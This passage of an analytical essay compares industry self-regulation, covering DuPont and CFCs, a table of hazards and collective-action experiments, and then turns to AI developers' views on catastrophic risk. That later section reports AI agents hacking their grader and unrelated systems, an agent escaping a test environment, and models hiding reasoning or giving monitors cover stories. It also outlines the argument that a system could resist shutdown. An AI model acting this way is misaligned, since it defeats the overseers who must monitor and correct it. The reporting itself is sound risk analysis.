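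Thomas Midgley, who had led the work on leaded gasoline, also led the General Motors team that developed CFCs in the late 1920s. CFCs were cheap and non-toxic, which made them much better refrigerants than the alternatives. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, break down there and release chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer would let through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. James Lovelock had already found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere.

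DuPont replied that the theory was unproven. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company joined other producers in spending $3 million to $5 million on academic research, and asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". Robert Kehoe had made a similar promise about leaded gasoline in 1925, but the CFC makers had no comparable control over the research. Maxwell and Briscoe report no private admissions like those of the cigarette makers' chemists, and DuPont's early doubts were probably sincere.

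In 1975 Johnson Wax, a customer of the CFC makers, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other large companies followed, and federal agencies then phased out most aerosol uses. As a result, American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market, while European producers went on selling CFCs for aerosols. The American producers had more factories than they needed, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

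In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences had predicted a 16 per cent loss of ozone, the EPA proposed to regulate other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against the proposal. New Academy reports then lowered the predicted loss to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its scientists had identified several, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

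### From a limit to a phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted it, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible. CFC production was growing again because of refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam, and in the summer of 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled what would happen if it kept growing. Ozone fell significantly in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted the conclusion that production should not rise above its existing level.

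In a public statement that September, DuPont still said that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. But it expected that scientists might need decades to settle the main uncertainties, so it concluded that it would be "prudent to limit" emissions in the meantime. In the 1970s the company had used uncertainty as a reason to wait. It now supported an international treaty and said companies could introduce substitutes in about five years with the necessary incentives.

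Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. The EPA had wanted a phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. Early in March 1988, three senators reminded DuPont of its promise to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, answered that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported.

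By then, measurements from aircraft had linked chlorine to the Antarctic hole. On 15 March an international panel reported that ozone had also fallen by up to 3 per cent over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, more than scientists had expected. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended almost eliminating CFCs, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase them out completely. DuPont's own analysis now suggested that even under the treaty, the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century.

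DuPont did not say when it would stop. The following month, 15 makers of foam food containers promised to switch to other chemicals by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. The container makers could buy a substitute, but DuPont still had to develop one for refrigerators.

### Testing the substitutes together

A company that built a factory for a new refrigerant could lose its investment if the chemical later turned out to cause cancer, so within months of the treaty the main producers set up the Programme for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing. All 17 of the world's major producers eventually sponsored it, according to *Industry's cooperative effort to test the health and safety of selected fluorocarbon alternatives*, and the tests were almost complete by late 1995.

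The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reports that eight companies agreed to share $2 million to $3 million worth of tests on one substitute, HCFC-141b. They hoped to finish in five years instead of six or seven. They still competed to develop the best way to manufacture the substitutes. In 1990, a British minister told Parliament about a second joint programme, which studied how the new chemicals would break down and how they would affect the ozone layer and the climate (Hansard).

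Every producer needed the same safety data, and the treaty had assured them of a market for any substitute that passed. The producers could cooperate without agreeing on how dangerous CFCs had been. But the programmes began only after governments had decided to restrict CFCs, so they are not an example of companies restraining themselves before the law required it.

### Why DuPont changed its position

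DuPont said it had simply followed the science, and the speed of its decision in March 1988 supports this. One manager later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences that week. DuPont's change of position in 1986 is harder to explain by the science. The company had fought regulation in 1980, when the Academy was predicting a 16 per cent loss of ozone, yet it accepted limits in 1986, when it still saw no immediate hazard and nobody had explained the Antarctic hole. Maxwell and Briscoe regard 1986 as the real turning point. Customers would not stay with a product whose supply might run short, so a cap on production was the first step towards replacing it.

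A second explanation is that DuPont expected to make more money from the substitutes. CFCs had become only marginally profitable, while the new chemicals would sell for five to ten times as much and few companies could make them. Customers could afford the higher price because CFCs were a tiny part of the cost of the final product. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add only $9. DuPont had known about possible substitutes since the 1970s, although European producers suspected it had made a secret technical breakthrough. It had shelved the substitutes because nobody would buy them while CFCs were available, so the prospect of profit depended on regulation.

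That prospect had become much more realistic by 1986. Steed and the director of the Alliance both believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. If only the United States had imposed rules, European companies would have kept their sales, as they had with aerosols. A treaty would bind them too, and DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol only after American officials assured it that its European rivals would gain no advantage. Those rivals had reluctantly accepted the case for limits, and only at levels that allowed some growth.

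Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political pressure, science and commercial interest were all necessary. The threat of American rules probably best explains why DuPont changed its position in 1986, and the new measurements explain why it did so again so quickly in 1988. The possibility of selling substitutes made both decisions much easier. DuPont accepted limits before it accepted that current emissions were dangerous, but these were limits that governments would impose on everybody.

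DuPont's commercial interests continued to shape its position. Some of its substitutes, the HCFCs, also destroyed ozone, although much less than CFCs. DuPont hoped to meet as much as 40 per cent of future demand with them and told Congress that the world could not manage the transition without them. Congress restricted them anyway in 1990. The next year DuPont urged the EPA to phase out CFCs faster. The substitutes earned DuPont less than it had hoped, because electronics companies, which bought its most profitable remaining CFC, did not wait for a replacement. They switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or stopped cleaning them.

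## What the industrial cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares hazards rather than industries. Each row covers the years when companies still had some choice about how to respond. The last column applies the four-part test of cost, outside checking, consequences and measured effect.

| Hazard | Did firms acknowledge it? | Did outside pressure come first? | Who could punish a laggard? | Did the remedy cut sales of the core product? | How far does the result meet the test? |
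|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents, US after 1979 | Yes | Yes, after Three Mile Island | The NRC, and INPO through insurers and fellow executives | No, safer plants ran more | Mostly, though the strongest penalty was the regulator's |
| Reactor accidents, Japan before 2011 | No, they treated a severe accident as practically impossible | Some, from campaigners and lawsuits | The regulator, which usually deferred to utilities | Only while plants closed for work | Hardly, with peer reviews but no consequences |
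| Lead in factories | Yes | Yes, after deaths and sales bans | States, by banning sales again | No | Partly, with far fewer poisonings but little outside inspection |
| Lead in exhaust | No | Yes, the same bans | Nobody until the EPA acted in 1973 | Yes | No, the limit cost almost nothing |
| Smoking | Not until 1997–2000 | Yes, from the FTC | The code's administrator, but members could resign | Yes | Barely |
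| Climate change | Some did from the late 1990s | Yes, the threat of emission limits | Nobody | Yes for fuel, no for leaks | No, BP's cuts were its own |
| Drilling accidents, US | Yes | Yes for the safety centre of 2011 | The federal regulator | No | Partly, and mainly through law |
| Illegal online content | Yes | Yes for terrorist material, less clearly for abuse images | Governments, for some failures | Hardly | Partly |
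| Harm to teenagers | No | Yes | Courts and governments | Yes | Barely |
| Chemical releases | Yes | Yes, after Bhopal | The trade association, which for years expelled nobody | Usually not | Partly, with no clear effect on pollution |
| CFCs | Not until 1988 | Yes, from customers and regulators | Governments | Yes, until substitutes were ready | No, the large cuts came through law |

Outside pressure came before collective action in almost every row. Such pressure may well be necessary, but it cannot explain why American reactor operators built a serious inspection system while cigarette makers wrote a weak advertising code, since both faced it. Whether the industry acknowledged the hazard varies more across the cases and matches the results fairly well. None of the six cases in which the industry disputed the hazard comes close to passing the test. Of the five in which it admitted the hazard,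 American reactors mostly pass and the others pass in part.

With so few cases, this pattern could be due to chance. Suppose one hazard in five leads to substantive self-regulation, whether the industry admits the hazard or disputes it. There would still be about a 26 per cent chance that none of six disputed hazards did so. If we count the lead factories as a second success, the rate becomes two in five and that chance drops to about 5 per cent. The strength of the pattern therefore depends on how we judge this borderline case.

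### Restraint without acknowledgment

Ethyl stopped selling leaded gasoline from May 1925 until 1926, giving up its main source of revenue while insisting that exhaust was safe. Judged by cost alone, this is the best candidate for a case of a company restraining itself without acknowledging a hazard. But cities and states had already begun to ban the fuel, and the crisis began with factory deaths that nobody could deny. Ethyl was also practically the only seller, so it did not have to persuade competitors to stop too.

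Competing cigarette makers offered together to stop advertising on radio and television, but this probably saved them money, and smoking did not fall as a result. Their 1970 agreement to print tar ratings was easier to check, but it cost them little and the ratings were misleading. The limit on lead in each gallon of gasoline was even weaker, since it allowed everything the companies expected to sell.

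DuPont supported limits on CFCs in 1986 while still saying that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. It is the most interesting candidate for self-regulation because its doubts were probably sincere. But it wanted governments to impose the limits on its competitors as well, so it was supporting regulation rather than regulating itself.

Peach Bottom suggests a narrower claim, that acknowledging a hazard may matter more for founding a scheme than for making each member comply with it later. Philadelphia Electric's executives would not accept that their own management was making an accident more likely, yet INPO helped force them out. An industry that agrees about a danger in general can evidently discipline a member that disagrees about its own plant, at least when a regulator has already closed that plant.

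None of these candidates passes all four parts of the test, so they don't disprove the claim that acknowledgment is necessary. But the cases aren't very strong evidence for it either, because for five of the six disputed hazards the obvious remedy was to sell less of the product, and companies might have refused to do that whatever they believed about the hazard.

### Acknowledgment without restraint

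The evidence is much weaker for the claim that companies will control a danger once they admit it. Members of a chemical makers' association accepted that toxic releases were a problem and signed a detailed code, but they did not clean up faster than other companies. Andrew King, who co-wrote the first study to show this, writes in an article for the Tuck School of Business that, after some resistance, the association changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining and helping members that fell short. His later research suggests that members became more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

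The companies had acknowledged the danger throughout, so any improvement in the programme is more likely to have come from better checking than from a change of belief. However, King was describing the influence of his own work, and a good management system is only indirect evidence of less pollution.

In drilling, a company can accept that blowouts kill people and still proceed with a job despite a known fault, or make it hard for workers to prevent a blowout. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that Halliburton's cement for the well had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. Halliburton's managers let the job go ahead anyway, apparently without first getting good results. In a survey of the rig's crew a few weeks before the blowout, 46 per cent felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

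Companies also followed their own industry's safety advice only in part. According to the National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023), offshore operators had not fully embraced the American Petroleum Institute's voluntary safety management standard before the government made it compulsory. Ten years after the blowout, their commitment to it was still uneven.

The industry's Center for Offshore Safety had 18 members in March 2021. They included only 11 of the roughly 60 operators working in American federal waters, according to *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators After Major Accidents*. The Petroleum Institute approves the Center's board members and annual plans, according to the same study. Membership grew after the Center cut its fee to a nominal amount, and Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore safety and regulation, reports that members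 accounted for 78 per cent of activity in 2024. But according to the blog, the data that companies volunteer are too incomplete to show how safe the industry is.

Serious punishment for a careless operator still has to come from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the federal regulator. BSEE can shut down an operation, but its fines can be very small. BSEE's *Civil Penalties Summary* (2026) records that Chevron paid $142,497 for violations connected with a 2023 accident that injured someone. Chevron earned $17.7 billion in 2024, which is roughly the amount of that fine every four minutes.

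### Accidents and ordinary use

Perhaps what companies admit depends on how much the admission would hurt them. Cigarettes, leaded gasoline, fossil fuels and social media did harm in normal use. A company that admitted this risked losing customers and helping people who wanted to sue it. Among companies with other kinds of hazard, fear of lawsuits also made some Canadian chemical makers reluctant to sign Responsible Care and discouraged TEPCO from adding protection against severe accidents.

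A reactor accident is different because it destroys the owner's plant and can lead governments to close competitors' plants, so preventing one protects future sales. Airlines and aircraft makers have a similar incentive. In the 1950s, when there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year, only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly, according to the oil spill commission. Between 1955 and 1991, the number of flights increased at least tenfold while accidents fell to four or five a year, so the accident rate per flight fell by about 97 per cent. Government regulation contributed, but Boeing could also see that fewer crashes would help it sell more aircraft.

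On this view, companies admit a danger mostly because doing so serves their financial interests, and they control it for the same reason. The timing of several admissions fits this explanation. Liggett conceded that smoking causes cancer when it could not have survived a large defeat in court, and DuPont accepted limits on CFCs when it could expect to sell the substitutes. If incentives explain both the admissions and the precautions, persuading executives that a danger is real may change very little.

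The two explanations, incentives and belief, are hard to separate using the table, because companies disputed most of the hazards whose remedy would cut sales. The exception is Japan, where utilities had a strong financial reason to prevent a meltdown, including unlimited liability, but treated one as practically impossible and did too little, so incentives alone do not explain their conduct. Philip Morris accepted the science on smoking and went on selling cigarettes, and the oil companies that accepted climate science kept producing oil, which belief alone does not explain.

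The earlier example of two invented firms helps reconcile these cases. A precaution is worth little to a company if its managers doubt the danger, or if other people would bear most of the damage. The obstacle in Japan was doubt, while in the cigarette and oil industries it was often that other people bore the damage.

Drilling shows that companies may take poor precautions even when they believe in the danger and have a large financial stake in avoiding it. Oil companies knew that wells could blow out. A blowout can destroy the rig and stop competitors from working, as happened in 2010, when the government suspended deepwater drilling for several months. Yet the companies' precautions were poor. Accidents were rare, the law capped liability for damages, and operators depended on contractors whose work they did not always check. The industry also had no equivalent of INPO, the nuclear power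 industry's self-regulatory body.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, faced close checks on one hazard and weak ones on another. INPO inspected its reactors. But political opposition had blocked government rules on coal ash, the toxic residue from power stations, and utilities relied on a voluntary plan. In 2008 one of the Authority's dams in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Utilities had opposed regulating ash, though, so their beliefs about the two hazards may have differed as well.

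### The limits of eleven cases

The rows are not independent. DuPont appears in the histories of leaded gasoline, chemical releases and CFCs, and Exxon's predecessor, Standard Oil of New Jersey, helped set up Ethyl. If a few companies had unusual habits, those habits affect several rows.

We also know much more about what executives privately believed in some industries than in others. Lawsuits opened the files of cigarette and social media companies, and lawyers drew attention to the most damaging documents. No court has opened the files of most of the companies that joined INPO or Responsible Care. Their executives may have privately doubted the danger they acknowledged in public, in which case the gap between acknowledgment and belief was wider than the table suggests.

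The choice of cases may be a bigger problem. Most of these hazards are well known because people were hurt. If an industry had doubted a danger but controlled it early, there would be few victims, no lawsuits and probably no history of the episode. We would therefore be unlikely to hear of the counterexample we are looking for.

### Experiments with a shared loss

In a laboratory, researchers can change what people know about a danger and keep everything else the same. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) did this with 400 students in Germany. They ran four versions of a game, each with ten groups of ten. Every student could buy up to 20 chips for a common fund. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group, including the buyer.

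In the basic version, everyone lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6, so it was well worth contributing if the others did. Students first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, neither of which was binding. They then made their real contributions at the same time.

Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one student contributed much less than pledged. In the second version, the students knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten groups avoided it.

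The third version fixed the loss at €15 but made the threshold uncertain. A computerised wheel chose the threshold, between 100 and 200 chips, after the students had contributed. Groups bought only 77 chips on average, compared with 151 when the threshold was known. Nine groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had reduced the probability only to 93 per cent. In the last version, both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, and groups bought 80 chips on average. All 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold suffered the loss.

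These students wanted to avoid the loss as much as the others did, but no single chip was likely to determine whether they avoided it. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) calculated how much uncertainty breaks cooperation. A student who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €0.95, because the chip would have paid back €0.05. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 10 chips, leaving one out adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing €15, an expected cost of €1.50. In a range of 20 chips the expected cost is only €0.75, so the student gains on average by leaving one out. The saving equals the expected cost at a range of 15.8 chips.

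The experiment compared five threshold ranges, with 100 students in each. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups made certain they would avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. When the range widened to between 140 and 160, every group suffered the loss. The share of students who contributed at least what they had pledged was 98 per cent with a known threshold, 80 per cent with the narrowest range and 18 per cent with the widest.

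Other experiments complicate this result. McBride (2009) found that a wider range of possible thresholds hinders collective action only in some cases. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people still cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none. A known threshold does not guarantee success either. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2017) describes an earlier game in which groups of six had to collect €120 over ten rounds. If they failed, they had a known 90 per cent chance of losing their remaining money, yet only about half the groups succeeded. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups may have done better because they could exchange pledges and the precaution was cheap compared with the loss.

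The players in these games face uncertain outcomes but don't disagree about the odds. Every student in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment knew the odds and knew that the others did too. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €6 cost of contributing an equal share. Companies that disagree about a danger, as AI developers do, may not agree that there is a loss to avoid.

We can use the basic game to see what such a disagreement might do. Buying 15 chips instead of none costs a student €5.25, after subtracting what the chips pay back. If the others buy just enough to make those 15 chips decisive, they are worth buying only if the student thinks there is at least a 35 per cent chance that the €15 loss is real. Suppose some students put the chance at 10 per cent and buy nothing. If two do this, the other eight can still reach 150 chips, but if three do, the remaining seven can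 reach only 140, because each can buy at most 20.

The calculation is different for cheap precautions. Ten cheap chips cost a student only €0.50 after the payback, while a 10 per cent chance of losing €15 is an expected loss of €1.50, so a doubter should buy the chips if they would decide the outcome. If every doubter did so, the group could reach 150 with as many as five doubters.

*Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022) simulates a closer case, in which agents face different levels of risk. Cooperation falls as the risks become more unequal, because high-risk agents contribute more but not enough to make up for low-risk agents. However, these agents differ in the danger they face, while rival companies may face the same danger and disagree about it.

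The students in these games also couldn't profit by misleading each other about the danger, because they all saw the same instructions and watched the wheel turn. Cigarette makers, by contrast, paid for research meant to keep open the question of whether smoking was harmful.

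## What AI developers say about catastrophic risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of three leading developers signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Microsoft's chief technology officer signed too, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement did not specify how AI might cause extinction, so the signatories could have had different dangers in mind.

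Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish two main routes to catastrophe. People might misuse AI, for example to make a biological weapon, or an AI system might escape human control and pursue goals that conflict with ours.

### Misuse

Most developers accept that misuse could be catastrophic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the serious risks of AI. In 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI all had safety frameworks that covered cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. That year, researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, warned that people could get around a model's safeguards to obtain dangerous content such as plans for making explosives.

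There is some direct evidence for the danger of misuse. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who took an AI system designed to find medicines and showed that it could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Companies also have less to lose by admitting this danger than by admitting that they could lose control of their models. A company can refuse dangerous requests and keep selling its model to everyone else, but the surest way to prevent loss of control is to stop making models more capable.

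### Loss of control

The argument that people could lose control of AI starts with the difficulty of specifying exactly what a system should do. A system with almost any goal has reason to keep running and to acquire resources, because both help it reach that goal. If it can improve itself, its abilities may soon exceed ours. When its developers notice a problem and try to shut it down, it may resist, and a system much cleverer than they are would probably succeed.

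Anthropic publicly accepts this danger and thinks it may be close. Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. First, since about the summer of 2026, AI has been doing more of the work of building its next generation. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and inspect their models and whether they hold back a dangerous one.

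OpenAI's leaders take a similar position. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that they would rather do without superintelligence altogether than let people lose control of the future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. But they also call it imperative to continue building smarter AI (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*). They did not propose a level for the first limit or name anyone to enforce it.

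Hassabis called the year's AI hacking incidents "early warning shots" at a summit in Dublin in October (The News International, *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'*, 2026). He thought today's systems were too weak to cause major damage but that bigger incidents could come within a year or two. In July, he had called for an AI standards body (Deutscher, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, 2026). At the Dublin summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said rogue AI behaviour had made 2026 a "sobering year". Microsoft wants AI systems to have "safety brakes" that let people slow them or shut them off.

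Musk has warned about losing control of AI for more than a decade. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Musk put the chance of annihilation at about 20 per cent in February 2025, and that he responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slowdown.

Meta used to be the most sceptical of the large American developers. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatened human existence, and in 2024 Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, was sceptical of speculative predictions about what AI would be able to do. Both have since left. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly. His statement is milder than what Amodei and Altman have written, but it doesn't dismiss the risk as LeCun did.

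DeepSeek has said much less about losing control of AI. One of its senior researchers gave a gloomy speech in November 2025, but he was mainly worried that AI would take people's jobs.

The clearest rejection comes from Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train the most capable models but does not compete to build those models. In January 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that respected people had done damage by spreading science-fiction stories about the end of the world. He also suggested that chief executives who asked governments for more regulation had a conflict of interest.

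Five of these eight companies therefore treat loss of control as a serious danger, but they may not mean the same thing by it. Smith's safety brake would help with a malfunctioning system that stops when someone tells it to, while the argument that worries Amodei is about a system that would not stop.

### What the largest companies disclose

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined what the world's 1,000 largest listed companies publicly say about AI risks. They selected the top 100 by market value and a random 100 of the other 900, and collected 539 of these companies' annual reports, policies and other official documents. A language model searched the documents for 24 kinds of risk, and people checked its decisions. The researchers counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

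Of the top 100 companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimated that 62 per cent of the top 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Each of the 100 companies in the random sample represents nine companies, so the estimate implies that 65 companies in the sample acknowledged no risk (32 + 9 × 65 = 617 companies out of 1,000).

The researchers compared these results with the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk and found no clear relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it. Experts placed the race between developers, the concentration of power and AI systems with dangerous capabilities among the most severe risks. None of the top 100 companies acknowledged the race or the concentration of power, and only four acknowledged dangerous capabilities.

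The top 100 included 13 developers of general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of them acknowledged that AI could discriminate against people, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users. Across the top 100, 35 companies acknowledged that AI could be used for weapons or cyberattacks. Here too, companies acknowledged the risk of misuse far more often than the risk of losing control of AI.

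These results are only indirect evidence about frontier developers. The sample omits OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they were not listed companies when the researchers drew it. The researchers also left out most speeches and interviews, as well as the safety documents that developers publish with individual models, so a warning like Hassabis's would not normally be included. They collected most of the material in January and February 2026, before the incidents that alarmed Amodei. And companies write annual reports largely to tell investors what could hurt the company, so a danger that falls mainly on everyone else may not appear even if executives believe it is real.

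### The comparison with tobacco and oil

The disagreement between Huang and Amodei could be sincere, or some companies could be denying in public what they accept in private, as cigarette makers did. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) see signs of the older pattern. They argue that companies followed what they call the "Deny and Delay Playbook" in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, paying for biased science and then saying there was not enough evidence to act.

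Casper and colleagues point out that technology companies employ or have funded a large share of AI researchers, and that companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. They also criticise a 2024 article that called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted far-reaching AI rules. Five of its 17 authors had commercial affiliations that the article did not list, and one was Meta's vice-president of AI research.

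Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled quotations and invite readers to guess which is about AI, to show how little the rhetoric has changed. One comes from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a California AI bill. But the same words can be evasive in one debate and reasonable in another. By 1965 the Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The 2024 letter was about mass-casualty harms that nobody had yet observed, and it came from politicians, not AI companies. DuPont also asked for more research before governments restricted CFCs, and its early doubts were probably sincere. We therefore can't infer much about what a company privately believes from its call for more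 evidence.

The disagreement is harder to settle because there has been no AI catastrophe. In the 1950s researchers could follow 180,000 men and count how many smokers died of lung cancer, but AI researchers have no catastrophes to count. A clean record also proves little. Casper and colleagues mention that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The Hugging Face incident doesn't settle the disagreement either, because Amodei sees it as a small version of a catastrophe, while a sceptic can point out that the agents hurt nobody.

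Independent experts also disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", because she doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe are meaningless without past cases to calibrate them.

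The 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted were more worried. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030 if organisations took no new precautions. But they counted financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, as well as a million deaths, and people who specialise in AI risk are probably more worried about it than other researchers.

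Honest people can disagree widely on a question like this. Someone who gives each of the four steps in the argument about control a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, will put the chance of all four at 66 per cent, while someone who gives each step 50 per cent will put it at 6 per cent.

The comparison with tobacco is also weakened because several of the leading AI companies stress the danger. Reynolds denied the evidence against cigarettes while its own chemists wrote that it was overwhelming, whereas Amodei and Altman have published their fears and asked for limits. Casper and colleagues made the comparison before the calls for a slowdown in 2026, and it now fits Anthropic and OpenAI less well than it fits companies that still play down the danger. Nobody has produced internal documents like the cigarette makers', even from those companies.

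### Do warnings serve the companies that give them?

Warnings about catastrophic risk can also be good for business. They can make a product sound powerful, and strict rules may be easier for a rich company to follow than for a new competitor. Karpf, who has long studied the writings of technology executives, notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

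Other critics argue that talk of extinction raises investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate and distracts people from present harms such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first claim. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise and also caused much of the worry about extinction. They add that many academics and others with no stake in an AI company signed the 2023 statement. This is a good answer to the charge that companies invented the danger, though it does not show that a company's own warnings are disinterested.

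A company can believe a warning and profit from it. In the 1950s Lorillard sold its filtered Kent cigarettes by frightening smokers about a danger that was real. DuPont supported a treaty on CFCs once it knew that its European competitors would gain no advantage. OpenAI likewise argues that all developers need shared rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind. Scepticism can also be profitable, since Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if developers slowed down. Executives' statements about the danger are therefore weak evidence of their beliefs when those statements suit their company's interests, and sacrifices are better evidence. OpenAI says that in September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of an isolated test environment. It says the pause hurt its competitive position, though outsiders cannot easily measure by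 how much.

### What employees fear

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. According to the sources, these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some have hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that they would put profit first.

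OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It said it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous and the report gives no figure for how many employees share their view, so worried employees may be overrepresented. Their fears also differ from those in the cigarette chemists' memos because the AI companies do not deny the hazard. Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making models do what people intend, wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". But the companies have evidence that outsiders lack. If their unreleased models really are deceiving their testers, those results could change some sceptics' minds,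 and withholding the best evidence may prolong a disagreement that is sincere today.

The employees and their executives seem to agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic but disagree about whether their own company has it under control. Philadelphia Electric's executives accepted that reactors were dangerous but did not accept that they themselves were the problem. Amodei warns AI developers against the same mistake. He writes that it would be easy to dismiss the Hugging Face incident as one company's failure, but that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He argues that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to them.

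## Whether AI developers' safety measures follow their stated beliefs

AI developers disagree about catastrophic risk, so their industry is a current test of whether firms must agree on a danger before they regulate themselves seriously. If belief matters, the worried companies should promise more than the sceptical ones, let outsiders check more, and keep their promises more reliably.

### The Frontier Model Forum

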